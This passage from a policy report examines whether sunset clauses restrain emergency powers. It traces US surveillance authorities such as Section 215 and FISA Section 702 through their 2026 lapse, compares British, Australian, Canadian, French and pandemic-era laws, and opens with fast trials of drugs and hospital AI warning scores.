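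British researchers did this for drugs in the RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020 and randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or with a possible treatment. By June, the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and about a fifth among those receiving oxygen. It had also shown that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, did not save lives. The FDA had authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine in March on much weaker evidence, and revoked the authorisation in June.

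The researchers saved time on paperwork but kept the random assignment. They used short forms, a simple main outcome (whether the patient was alive after 28 days) and hospitals across a national health service. This made T in the formula small without lowering q much, where q is the chance of catching a serious flaw.

AI would be harder to test this way because a drug works much the same in every hospital, while a warning score depends on local records and how staff respond to it. RECOVERY also began with existing drugs whose side effects doctors mostly knew. But a hospital system could have shown the Epic score to staff on some wards and hidden it on others. With 16,000 patients already receiving scores, it would not have needed to wait for volunteers. Wynants and colleagues saw similar waste in the research, where hundreds of teams built similar models but very few compared them on the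 same patients.

### Do hospitals test first now?

Published evidence suggests that independent testing still lags behind adoption. Patel and colleagues searched for independent checks of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025 and found 22 suitable studies, covering 34 sites. Epic's record system has about 41% of the American inpatient market. A hospital choosing a tool can therefore seldom look up how it performed somewhere similar. These figures do not show that most hospitals skip testing, since many may test the tools privately and never publish the results.

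A single check before launch would not be enough either. Patel and colleagues found that performance varied widely between sites for every tool whose results they pooled, and they recommend that each hospital validate a tool locally before using it. Performance can also drift as patients and treatments change.

Outside tests can be quick. Researchers at Michigan built an open-source deterioration model and tested it at 12 other hospital centres, using a method that avoided the usual difficulties of sharing patient data. According to the University of Michigan's *Open-source patient model tops industry standard*, it was over 21% more accurate than Epic's index. Hospitals that set up a similar network before the next emergency could then test a new tool at several sites at once.

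## What happened when US surveillance powers reached their expiry dates?

Almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check a secret surveillance programme the way a hospital can check a warning score against what later happened to its patients. The fresh vote that a sunset clause forces is therefore especially valuable for surveillance. The US Congress has set expiry dates for surveillance powers since 2001 and has usually renewed the powers. In 2015 it sharply cut back one programme that a leak had exposed. It let powers lapse in 2020 and again in June 2026, but savings clauses allowed much of the surveillance to continue.

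### The PATRIOT Act's temporary powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Members of both parties were uneasy about granting so much power so quickly, and they set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005.

As that date approached, a group of senators held up renewal to win more privacy protections. On 16 December 2005 The New York Times revealed that President George W. Bush had let the National Security Agency (NSA) eavesdrop inside the United States without warrants. That day the Senate's leaders fell short of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. Congress passed two short extensions and reached a deal in March 2006.

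The deal made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and gave the other two a new end date. One of the two allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single court order. The other, Section 215, let the FBI ask a court to make a business hand over "any tangible things", such as records, for a terrorism or espionage investigation. A third power, from 2004, now had the same end date. It let the government wiretap a "lone wolf", a foreigner suspected of terrorism who had no known link to a foreign group. Congress kept renewing it, although officials acknowledged in 2019 that they had never used it.

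In exchange for their votes, the senators who held out won a clearer right for businesses to challenge Section 215 orders and a requirement that the Justice Department's inspector general audit the FBI's demands for records. In March 2007 those audits exposed widespread misuse of national security letters, which the FBI uses to obtain records without a judge's approval. Without the deadline, Congress would have had much less reason to order the audits.

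| Expiry date | What Congress did | How |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Made 14 provisions permanent and renewed two to the end of 2009 | House 251–174, then two short extensions, then Senate 89–10 |
| 31 December 2009 | Renewed the three remaining powers to 27 May 2011 | Three short extensions |
| 27 May 2011 | Renewed them to 1 June 2015 | House 250–153, Senate 72–23 |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse, then restored them a day later with Section 215 narrowed | House 338–88, Senate 67–32 |
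| 15 December 2019 | Renewed them to 15 March 2020 | Part of a spending bill |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse | The two chambers never agreed on a bill |

### The phone records programme

Two months after the 2006 renewal, the government persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve intelligence surveillance, to read Section 215 very broadly. The law covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and officials argued that all of a phone company's call records were relevant because the NSA needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. Companies then sent the NSA daily lists of which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what was said.

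The NSA kept the records for five years. An analyst could start from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and trace its calls outwards up to three steps. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, one search would cover 5,625 numbers at the second step and 421,875 at the third.

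Congress renewed Section 215 four times between 2009 and 2011 while this was secret. The government had prepared classified briefing papers, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the 2011 paper on to other members, so some of them voted without knowing what they were renewing. The regular public votes that Hamilton relied on can't restrain a government if the voters and some of the legislators don't know what those votes authorize.

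In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. One of the first published was the court order for Verizon's call records. Officials responded that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, acknowledged under Senate questioning that October that the domestic phone records had been important in only one or perhaps two of them.

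The oversight board examined the classified evidence and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI could have found him without the programme. A three-to-two majority also concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme.

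The dissenters thought that counting decisive cases was too strict a test. After an attack abroad, for example, the records could quickly show whether the attackers had contacts in the United States, and if they had none, investigators could move on to other work. A list of foiled plots would leave out this real benefit. But investigators could get much the same answer by asking the phone companies about the attackers' numbers, so this benefit doesn't justify collecting everyone else's records.

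### Did the deadline end bulk collection?

A bill to end bulk collection won 58 votes in the Senate in November 2014, two short of the 60 it needed. The following June, a similar bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, passed by 67 to 32, even though Republicans, who had mostly opposed the earlier bill, had since taken control of the Senate. The main difference was the deadline. Blocking reform in November had left the programme in place, but by June, blocking reform would have ended Section 215 altogether. Senators who wanted to keep some version of the power therefore had a reason to vote for a narrower one.

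Congress faced other pressure besides the deadline. President Obama had already asked for the change, Snowden's disclosures had given opponents the facts, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not permit bulk collection. Still, Congress did not pass a law until the expiry date arrived, after two years of public anger.

This is the clearest case of a sunset clause reducing operations. The NSA stopped bulk collection when the power lapsed, resumed it about four weeks later for a transition period, and ended it for good on 29 November 2015. From then on, the companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those within two steps of a specific number the court had approved.

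Even the narrower system collected 534 million call records from 40 targets in 2017, including many duplicates. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had gathered under the new law because companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It had shut the system down by early 2019. The oversight board later found that the system had cost $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those leads resulted in a significant investigation.

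That shutdown came before the next expiry date, and technical faults and poor results explain it better than the sunset clause does. Even so, the Trump administration asked Congress in August 2019 to make the legal authority permanent in case it became useful later.

All three powers then lapsed on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate had passed different renewal bills, but Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto, and the House dropped the matter. Section 215 went back to its narrower form from before 2001, which covers only a few kinds of business, such as car rental firms and storage facilities. A savings clause with no end date lets the FBI use the old version for any investigation that began, or any offence that occurred, before the lapse. The FBI can keep an investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service open for decades,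 so the power may never really have ended for some of the FBI's most important work.

### What Section 702 collects

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, the section lets the government monitor, without a warrant, foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad, and compel US technology and telecommunications companies to help. The government may not target Americans or permanent residents.

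Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the court with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the information collected. If the court approves the rules, the government can send companies orders, called directives, for up to a year without the court approving each target. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), a report by NPR's Eric McDaniel, puts the number of foreign targets in the hundreds of thousands.

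Suppose the NSA targets the email account of a suspected Hezbollah financier in Beirut. The email company hands over his messages, including exchanges with a cousin in Detroit whom the agencies did not target. If an FBI agent later searches a database of Section 702 material for her address, the agent can read those exchanges without showing a judge any reason to suspect her. The agencies call this search a US person query.

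The main dispute in Congress is whether that search should need a warrant. Baker (2026), answering questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee, stresses that US law fully authorised the original interception. On this view, the agent is only searching material the government already holds lawfully. A warrant would also be hard to get for many legitimate searches because it requires probable cause. An agent who wants to warn the victim of a foreign hacking campaign, for example, has no reason to suspect the victim of anything.

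Supporters of a warrant reply that the FBI would need one to get the cousin's messages directly from her email account, and that she keeps her rights even though the man in Beirut has none. They have proposed exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent, which would cover many of the victims. The Intercept (2026) reports that a federal court strengthened their case by finding that the FBI violated one man's rights when it searched a Section 702 database without a warrant.

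### Renewals from 2012 to 2024

| Expiry date | What Congress did | How |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed Section 702 for five years, unchanged | House 301–118, Senate 73–23 |
| 31 December 2017 | Renewed it to the end of 2023 with a limited warrant rule | One short extension, then House 256–164, Senate 65–34 |
| 31 December 2023 | Renewed it to 19 April 2024 | Part of the annual defence bill |
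| 19 April 2024 | Renewed it for two years with 56 changes | House 273–147, Senate 60–34 |
| 20 April 2026 | Renewed it to 30 April, then to 12 June | Two short extensions |
| 12 June 2026 | Let it lapse | The House rejected another extension on 11 June |

The 2012 renewal, six months before Snowden's disclosures, added no new limits. Senators rejected an amendment that would have asked the agencies to estimate how many Americans' communications they were collecting.

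By 2018 legislators knew much more, but their main concession was only to require the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. The rule was so narrow that, five years later, the oversight board found the FBI had never obtained such an order.

In 2023 the Biden administration began campaigning to renew Section 702 ten months before the deadline. Roll Call's *US launches push to renew key foreign surveillance tool* (2023) quotes a letter in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence assured Congress that officials had taken "remedial steps" when they found violations. A court opinion released in May showed that FBI staff had improperly searched Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, including for information on people arrested at racial justice protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors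 to a congressional campaign.

Congress was not ready to settle the matter by December, so it attached a four-month extension to the defence bill, which few members were willing to vote against. Before the extension ended, the administration asked the surveillance court for another year's approval. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, objected that the surveillance could then continue "even if Congress declined to reauthorize the statute". The savings clause would work this way two years later.

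In April 2024, a House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212 to 212 tie. The Senate passed the renewal around midnight on the surveillance law's last day. In the House, 88 Republicans had opposed the bill, according to California Insider's *Congress Grapples With Spy Law Renewal as Deadline Looms*. Its supporters had cut the renewal from five years to two to win over others.

The 2024 law made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop. FBI staff now need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search for an American. The law also banned collecting messages that merely mention a target, a practice the NSA had stopped in 2017 after repeatedly breaking the court's rules. But Congress also expanded the programme by requiring more kinds of companies to assist with it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports a warrant rule, told CyberScoop "I don't think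 we know" what good the law has done.

### The lapse of June 2026

In March 2026 the Trump administration sought to extend the law for 18 months without changes. Members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, wanted a shorter extension and some reforms. With the law due to expire on 20 April, both chambers passed a 10-day extension. The House approved a three-year renewal on 29 April, but the Senate did not pass it, so Congress moved the deadline again, to 12 June.

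Michigan Public reports that there were then signs of progress towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. In early June, however, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who normally supported the programme refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's pick. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him "extraordinarily unqualified".

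On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of FISA Section 702. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reports that 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed it. The law expired at the end of the next day, for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the expiry.

The power lapsed because Republicans who wanted a warrant rule and Democrats who distrusted one appointee together had enough votes to block renewal, not because Congress had studied the evidence and found the programme inadequate. A permanent law would not have given either group that chance. The sunset clause let legislators respond to a change in who would be using the power, which may be as good a reason to reconsider it as a change in the threat.

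Leaders of both parties had warned of serious danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that roughly 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on the authority. Roll Call found that by mid-July Congress had moved on to other business and was in no hurry to restore the authority. Trump had also complicated renewal by announcing on 17 June that he would not approve it without an unrelated elections bill.

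### Why collection continued

The surveillance continued after 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive already in force "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date, under the same rules and court.

The court had given its annual approval in March, as Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported in April, citing three unnamed people. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Rescinds Anti-Weaponization Order and Addresses the May 19 Release* (2026) includes the transcript of a Senate hearing on 15 July at which Senator Chris Coons said the court had certified the programme in March but "found compliance deficiencies". The end date is less certain because the order is still classified. The Brennan Center's *Section 702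 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates the approval to 17 March 2026, and according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Representative Jamie Raskin said it would last until at least 17 March 2027. If so, the government can keep collecting for at least 278 days after the law expired.

Some legislators feared that companies would stop cooperating. A similar dispute arose in 2008, when a temporary law that preceded Section 702 lapsed and Yahoo refused to obey a directive. The court ruled that the directive was still binding. Roll Call says nobody has tested in court this time whether directives outlast the law, but the current wording is at least as clear as the wording the court applied to Yahoo. It also continues to protect companies that comply from lawsuits, while those that refuse risk fines of at least $250,000 a day.

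During those nine months the agencies lose less than "lapse" implies. Privacy advocates publicised the savings clause to show legislators that they could vote against a bad bill without endangering anyone. They were right, and this probably made the vote on 11 June easier, but it also meant that the lapse put little pressure on the government to accept reforms.

The expiry also ended a legal protection for Americans abroad. Few people on either side wanted this. The end date applied to all of FISA's Title VII, including the rule that the government needs a court order to target an American who is abroad. Before 2008 the Attorney General's approval was enough. The Justice Department had warned Congress in an undated letter that a lapse would roll back "statutory protections for U.S. persons". The rule's savings clause protects only orders that already existed when the rule expired.

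Some senators also sought a way around the expiry date. On 6 June Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies find other ways to monitor the affected targets. They wrote that officials should, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

### The agencies' case for renewal

The government says over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702, according to Michigan Public. Matthew Olsen, a senior Justice Department official under Biden, warned in 2023 that the country would lose "absolutely critical insights" if the law expired or Congress weakened it.

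The oversight board's findings support much of this. In July 2014, six months after it criticised the phone records programme, the board reported that Section 702 was valuable and that its core was lawful. It had reviewed about 30 cases in which information collected under Section 702 first alerted investigators to a terrorist or plot. In 2009, for example, the NSA intercepted an email to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan from Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway.

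Individual court orders would be a poor substitute. The government would have to give the court evidence that each target was a foreign power or its agent, and many useful targets, such as a supplier who unknowingly sells parts to a weapons programme, would not qualify. Officials also could not write the hundreds of thousands of applications needed.

This is a good case for keeping the collection, but it doesn't show that the FBI needs to search for Americans without a warrant. In 2023 a three-to-two majority of the oversight board recommended that a court approve such searches, after finding that the government had offered little evidence of their value. In the break-even formula, r is the share of the feared loss that a measure prevents. It appears to be high for watching foreigners but is largely unproven for searching for Americans. Officials who cite the president's briefing treat the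 two as one programme.

Defenders of the current rules can point to the FBI's improved compliance. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (Senate Republican Leader, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial that puts the FBI's compliance rate at 98.6%. That suggests agents now mostly follow the rules, though the rate doesn't measure whether the rules protect people well enough.

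Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, was more moderate. He told NPR in June that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk when Congress could reduce it to zero. An unchanged renewal would have removed the small danger that companies would stop cooperating. But Gerstell doesn't mention that it would also have deprived opponents of their best chance to win a warrant rule.

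### What the deadlines achieved

The largest change in the government's use of Section 702 is a fall in FBI searches for Americans. The FBI made almost 3 million of these searches in 2021, about 119,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024, according to official figures. A single investigation into foreign hacking accounted for roughly 1.9 million of the 2021 searches, but even excluding those, the number fell by about 99% in three years.

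The 2024 law can't explain most of the fall, which began long before Congress passed it. According to Lawfare, many of the law's provisions wrote into law steps the FBI had already taken. The FBI had changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which many had previously searched by accident. It had also required senior approval for politically sensitive searches.

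The sunset clause may still deserve some of the credit. FBI leaders knew they would have to defend the programme in 2023, and officials cited the improvements when they asked for renewal. But the surveillance court was also pressing the FBI to change, and it reviews the rules every year, with or without a deadline from Congress. Much of the public evidence of misuse also came from the court's opinions. The deadline probably helped most by giving the government a reason to fix the problems before legislators voted, and by making Congress pay attention to the court's findings.

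Disclosure has been less reliable. Cotton and Warner asked the administration in April 2026 to publish the court's March opinion within 15 days, but it was still classified at the July hearing. When legislators voted on the programme's future in June, the public could not read the court's latest account of its faults. Coons asked acting Attorney General Todd Blanche whether he would release the opinion, and Blanche said the department would "continue to look at that" and that Section 702 needed renewing. The oversight board has also been weaker since January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

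Sunset clauses have worked best as a source of bargaining power for a determined minority. Opponents used them to win audits in 2006, an end to the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and a shorter renewal in 2024. But opponents did not win a general warrant requirement for searches in any of these contests, and expiry dates have otherwise stopped very little collection.

### The push to renew before the new Congress

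In November 2026 supporters of Section 702 tried again to restore it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they wanted to attach an extension to the annual defence bill, as Congress had done in 2023. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names two of them as Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Both Democrats were acting before their party took control of Congress in January.

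Baratta expects the new majority to reform the programme, so the timing of the renewal matters. Opponents would have a better chance to demand a vote on a warrant rule if the renewal were a separate bill. If the extension is part of the defence bill, a legislator who wants to stop it may have to vote against the whole military budget. Senator Ron Wyden, who has campaigned for reform for years, opposed any renewal before January without major changes, and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them. The outcome was still undecided on 20 November.

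The law's expiry will not affect collection until the court's approval runs out in March 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target whose messages they want from American companies. The court normally grants only hundreds of such orders a year, so most of the surveillance would have to stop unless the president tried to continue it by executive order.

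## Have expiry dates ended emergency powers in other countries?

Expiry dates have ended some emergency powers outside the United States, more often after the pandemic than after terrorist attacks. Britain and Canada let counter-terrorism powers lapse, but police had seldom or never used them. Australia has renewed its powers for more than 20 years, often adding to them, and France made its temporary powers permanent.

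### Temporary for decades

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It let police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, called the powers draconian, and Parliament set them to expire after six months. But Parliament kept renewing them, passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and after 26 years put most of the powers into the permanent Terrorism Act 2000. The main exception was the exclusion power, which the government let lapse in 1998, shortly before the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland.

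Australia's longest-running example is the power of its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, to obtain a warrant to question someone it does not suspect of any crime. Refusing to answer can mean five years in prison. The original law of 2003 also let ASIO detain people for up to seven days. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) says that the opposition agreed to the law only because it would expire after three years, which the opposition leader, Simon Crean, called a "test run".

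When the three years ended, a parliamentary committee recommended renewing the powers for five years, but Parliament renewed them for ten. In 2014, before the next scheduled review, Parliament extended them again because of the war in Iraq and Syria. By then Bret Walker, the independent official who reviewed Australia's security laws, had found the questioning power effective and worth keeping. He could find no scenario, real or hypothetical, that required the detention power, which ASIO had never asked to use.

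Parliament dropped the detention power in 2020, eight years after Walker's report. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Powers to Be Made Permanent*, Parliament also widened the questioning power and lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14.

In 2025 the government tried to remove the end date altogether. It first extended the powers from September 2025 to March 2027 through a bill that, as Parliament of Australia's *Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025* (2025) explains, made no other change. A second bill would have made the powers permanent. The Law Council, which represents Australian lawyers, objected in *Extraordinary ASIO powers should not become permanent without further justification* (2025) that this would remove the safeguard of periodic review. Parliament's intelligence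 committee still supported making the powers permanent, as Parliament of Australia's *Tackling terrorism* (2026) reports, and the lower house passed the bill in February 2026.

In June, the government dropped its plan to make the questioning power permanent, after opposition from the public and smaller parties. Parliament passed the bill on 20 August with a new three-year limit, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO’s “Police State” Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026). But the bill also expanded the power, letting ASIO question adults about sabotage, communal violence, attacks on the defence system and serious threats to the border. Parliament also kept ASIO's power to question children, which ASIO itself had suggested ending in 2024.

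Australia's other main counter-terrorism powers date from 2005. Control orders let a court restrict a person's movements, contacts and use of technology, and preventative detention orders allow up to 48 hours in custody to stop an imminent attack. Both were due to expire after ten years, but Parliament has extended them several times. One extension, described in Parliament of Australia's *Counter-Terrorism and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2023* (2023), moved the expiry date to 7 December 2026.

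In August 2026 the government introduced a bill to extend these powers to December 2029. In *Bolstering Australia's Counter-Terrorism Laws* (2026), Attorney-General Michelle Rowland justified it by citing the attack at Bondi in December 2025, which killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration. The bill would also raise the maximum length of control orders for 14- to 17-year-olds from three months to 12. On 20 November, Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of "Fascist-Ready" Counterterrorism Laws* (2026) reported that a counter-terrorism bill had passed, probably this one.

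The opposition said the powers "must not lapse" but complained about the timing. Julian Leeser, one of its MPs, objected to "false urgency" in his speech on the *Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*. The government had known the expiry date since 2023, and it had received an independent review of some of the powers more than three years before it responded, on the day it introduced the bill. Andrew Wallace, another opposition MP, argued in his speech on the bill (2026) that ministers can't "expect parliament to wave them through" after letting the time run down. A sunset clause is supposed to let legislators reconsider a hasty law calmly, but a government that waits until the last few months can use the expiry date to hurry them again.

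### Powers that ended in a replacement

After September 11, Britain let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. This power also needed renewal, but only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 renewal debate, including the minister who proposed renewal. In December 2004, the country's highest court ruled that the detentions breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and Parliament replaced the power in March 2005. The ruling did far more than the expiry date to end the detentions.

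The replacement was Britain's own version of control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day and force them to move to another town. Ministers used them on 52 people. The powers expired every year unless both houses approved an order from the Home Secretary. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, debates on renewing counter-terrorism powers in general often last no more than 90 minutes, and members must accept or reject the order as a whole.

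Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, in 2006, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). Some peers tried harder to stop renewal, although by convention the Lords do not vote it down. The Lords defeated a motion against renewal by 135 votes to 48 in 2009, and a similar one by only 57 to 49 in 2010.

A new coalition government replaced control orders in December 2011 with a milder version called TPIMs, which lasted at most two years and could not force anyone to move to another town. Annual votes may have kept control orders controversial, but an election changed the policy. Parliament then restored forced relocation in 2015. The following year, a committee spent 32 minutes on renewing TPIMs for another five years, and the whole House of Commons approved the renewal without a debate.

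France replaced a state of emergency with permanent law. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, which let officials search homes and confine people to a set area without a judge's prior approval. Parliament extended it six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, just after a new counter-terrorism law took effect.

This law, known as SILT, kept narrower versions of several emergency powers. Police needed a judge's approval to search a home, and officials who restricted someone's movements had to leave them enough freedom for a normal working and family life. Officials could also close places of worship and set up "protection perimeters", where guards check people as they enter. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them by seven months, and made them permanent in July 2021. It also tried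 to raise the maximum length of some restrictions on released prisoners from one year to two, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck that down, so the one-year limit remained even though the powers no longer had an expiry date.

The powers have remained in heavy use. Officials set up 88 protection perimeters for the 2024 Olympics, according to the French parliamentary report *Bilan des Jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité* (Martineau and Peu, 2025). The report describes the use of administrative restrictions at the Games as massive and unprecedented. But it attributes the Games' safety mainly to the huge number of police, soldiers, guards and volunteers, so it is hard to tell how much the SILT powers contributed.

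### Two lapses

The clearest British example of an emergency power expiring is extended detention without charge. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 90 days without charge. Parliament refused but raised the limit from 14 days to 28. The extra 14 days would expire unless Parliament renewed them, normally each year.

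Parliament did so four times. In the 2009 debate, the Conservative peer Pauline Neville-Jones said she could not support a change with security implications after a "short and incomplete debate, uninformed about the current terrorist threat". A sunset clause is meant to make supporters of a power prove it is still needed, but here a lack of information seems to have helped keep the power in force.

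In 2010 the new coalition renewed the 28-day limit for only six months while it reviewed the policy, then let it lapse in January 2011. Police had held just 11 people for more than 14 days, and none since 2007. The lapse did not change what police were doing at the time, but it stopped them from holding anyone longer than 14 days in future. Ministers also drafted emergency bills that could bring back the 28-day limit.

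Canada used its two powers even less. In December 2001 Parliament let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism at "investigative hearings", and let police arrest someone to prevent an attack when they lacked the evidence for a charge. Both powers were set to expire after about five years. Police had made no preventive arrests by then. Prosecutors had sought one investigative hearing, over the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight, but it never took place.

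Stephen Harper's Conservative government wanted to extend the powers for another three years, but it had only a minority in the House of Commons. The Liberals, who had created the powers when in government, now opposed them, and the House rejected the extension by 159 votes to 124. The powers lapsed in March 2007.

By 2013 Harper had a majority. That April the House voted 183 to 93 to restore both powers, nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing and two days after police announced arrests over a plot to derail a train in Canada. This time the Liberals voted in favour. The powers had lapsed for six years, but this probably changed little in practice because police had barely tried to use them. Parliament repealed investigative hearings in 2019.

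### Pandemic laws

The UK passed its Coronavirus Act on 25 March 2020, two days after the first national lockdown began. Molloy (2020) describes it as a wave of temporary measures, some amending existing law and others creating new powers. Most would expire after two years. The House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them, and ministers could end individual powers early.

Ministers ended some of the Act's powers before the deadline, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. One power that ended early let police detain people who might be infectious. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed charges under the Act, it found that police had used the power wrongly in every case. Parliament made remote court hearings permanent through another law.

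England's lockdowns mostly relied on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date. Ministers used it to make regulations that closed businesses and kept people at home. Those regulations had their own end dates, but the power to make new ones remains.

The EU Digital COVID Certificate showed that a traveller had been vaccinated, recently tested negative or recovered from COVID. The scheme began on 1 July 2021 for one year. The EU extended it once, in 2022, because another dangerous wave was still possible, and let it end on 30 June 2023. Most member states had stopped asking travellers for certificates long before then. The technology stayed in use after the legal scheme ended, because the World Health Organization adopted it for its own network of health certificates.

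France also ended its pandemic powers. In March 2020 it created a "state of health emergency" that allowed curfews and lockdowns. Parliament extended the legal framework more than once before ending it in the summer of 2022. By then President Macron's allies had lost their majority in the National Assembly, and the Assembly had rejected the government's plan to keep the option of requiring health passes for travellers.

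| Power | Outcome | Time in force |
|---|---|---|
| UK Coronavirus Act | Most temporary powers lapsed | 2 years |
| EU COVID certificate | Renewed once, then lapsed | 2 years |
| French health emergency | Renewed, then ended | 2 years 4 months |
| UK 28-day detention | Renewed four times, then lapsed | 4½ years |
| Canadian hearings and preventive arrest | Lapsed, then restored | 5 years, then a 6-year gap |
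| French state of emergency | Renewed six times, then replaced by narrower powers | 2 years |
| UK indefinite detention of foreigners | Replaced after a court ruling | 3 years 3 months |
| UK control orders | Renewed six times, then replaced by narrower powers | 6 years 9 months |
| ASIO detention | Dropped at a renewal | 17 years |
| ASIO questioning | Renewed, with wider grounds | 23 years so far |
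| Australian control orders | Renewed repeatedly | About 21 years so far |
| French SILT powers | Converted | Under 4 years as temporary law |
| UK terrorism act of 1974 | Mostly converted | 26 years as temporary law |

### How often do legislators renew?

The renewal rate in cases like these depends heavily on what one counts. Britain's Parliament renewed control orders six times before replacing them, and the 28-day detention limit four times before letting it lapse. Ten of the 12 decisions were renewals, a rate of 83%, yet both powers are gone. A five-year limit would have required far fewer renewals over the same period and made the rate look lower, even if the powers had lasted just as long.

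Scholars also tend to study the most controversial laws, which are often the ones governments most want to keep. A minor power that lapses attracts little attention. Few laws have a sunset clause. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) found only two federal anti-terrorism laws in Australia with one. Later laws have added more sunset clauses, including one for police powers to disrupt online crime that were due to expire in September 2026, but Australia has passed more than 100 counter-terrorism laws since 2001.

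A renewal can also change the powers substantially. ASIO lost its detention power at a renewal in 2020, while Parliament used the 2026 renewal to widen the agency's powers. Simply counting renewals would class both as failures of the sunset clause. Some renewals are also reasonable. The Bondi attack makes it hard to argue that Australia's terrorism threat had passed, though it does not prove that control orders work.

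The comparative studies mostly avoid this problem by examining whether legislators reviewed the powers properly. *Do sunset clauses work*, a 2016 paper on two Australian and three UK laws, infers from parliamentary debates that legislators wanted sunset clauses to make governments answer for exceptional powers, and concludes that the clauses did not achieve this. McGarrity and colleagues likewise examine how sunset clauses affect scrutiny before a law passes and review afterwards. Blackbourn and McGarrity think the ASIO clause served only as a "spoonful of sugar" to help the opposition accept the law.

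The quality of the debate does not show whether an expiry date restrains a power, although poor debate is a real failing. Parliament could renew a useful power after an excellent debate, or let a bad one lapse because a minority government lost a vote. Canada's powers lapsed in 2007 partly because of party politics, and the lapse still ended them for six years.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues from the American experience that sunset clauses make excessive laws easier to pass and then fail to correct them, so they entrench the mistakes they are supposed to prevent. She thinks this happens mainly because supporters make wrong assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date and underestimate the president's influence over counter-terrorism policy.

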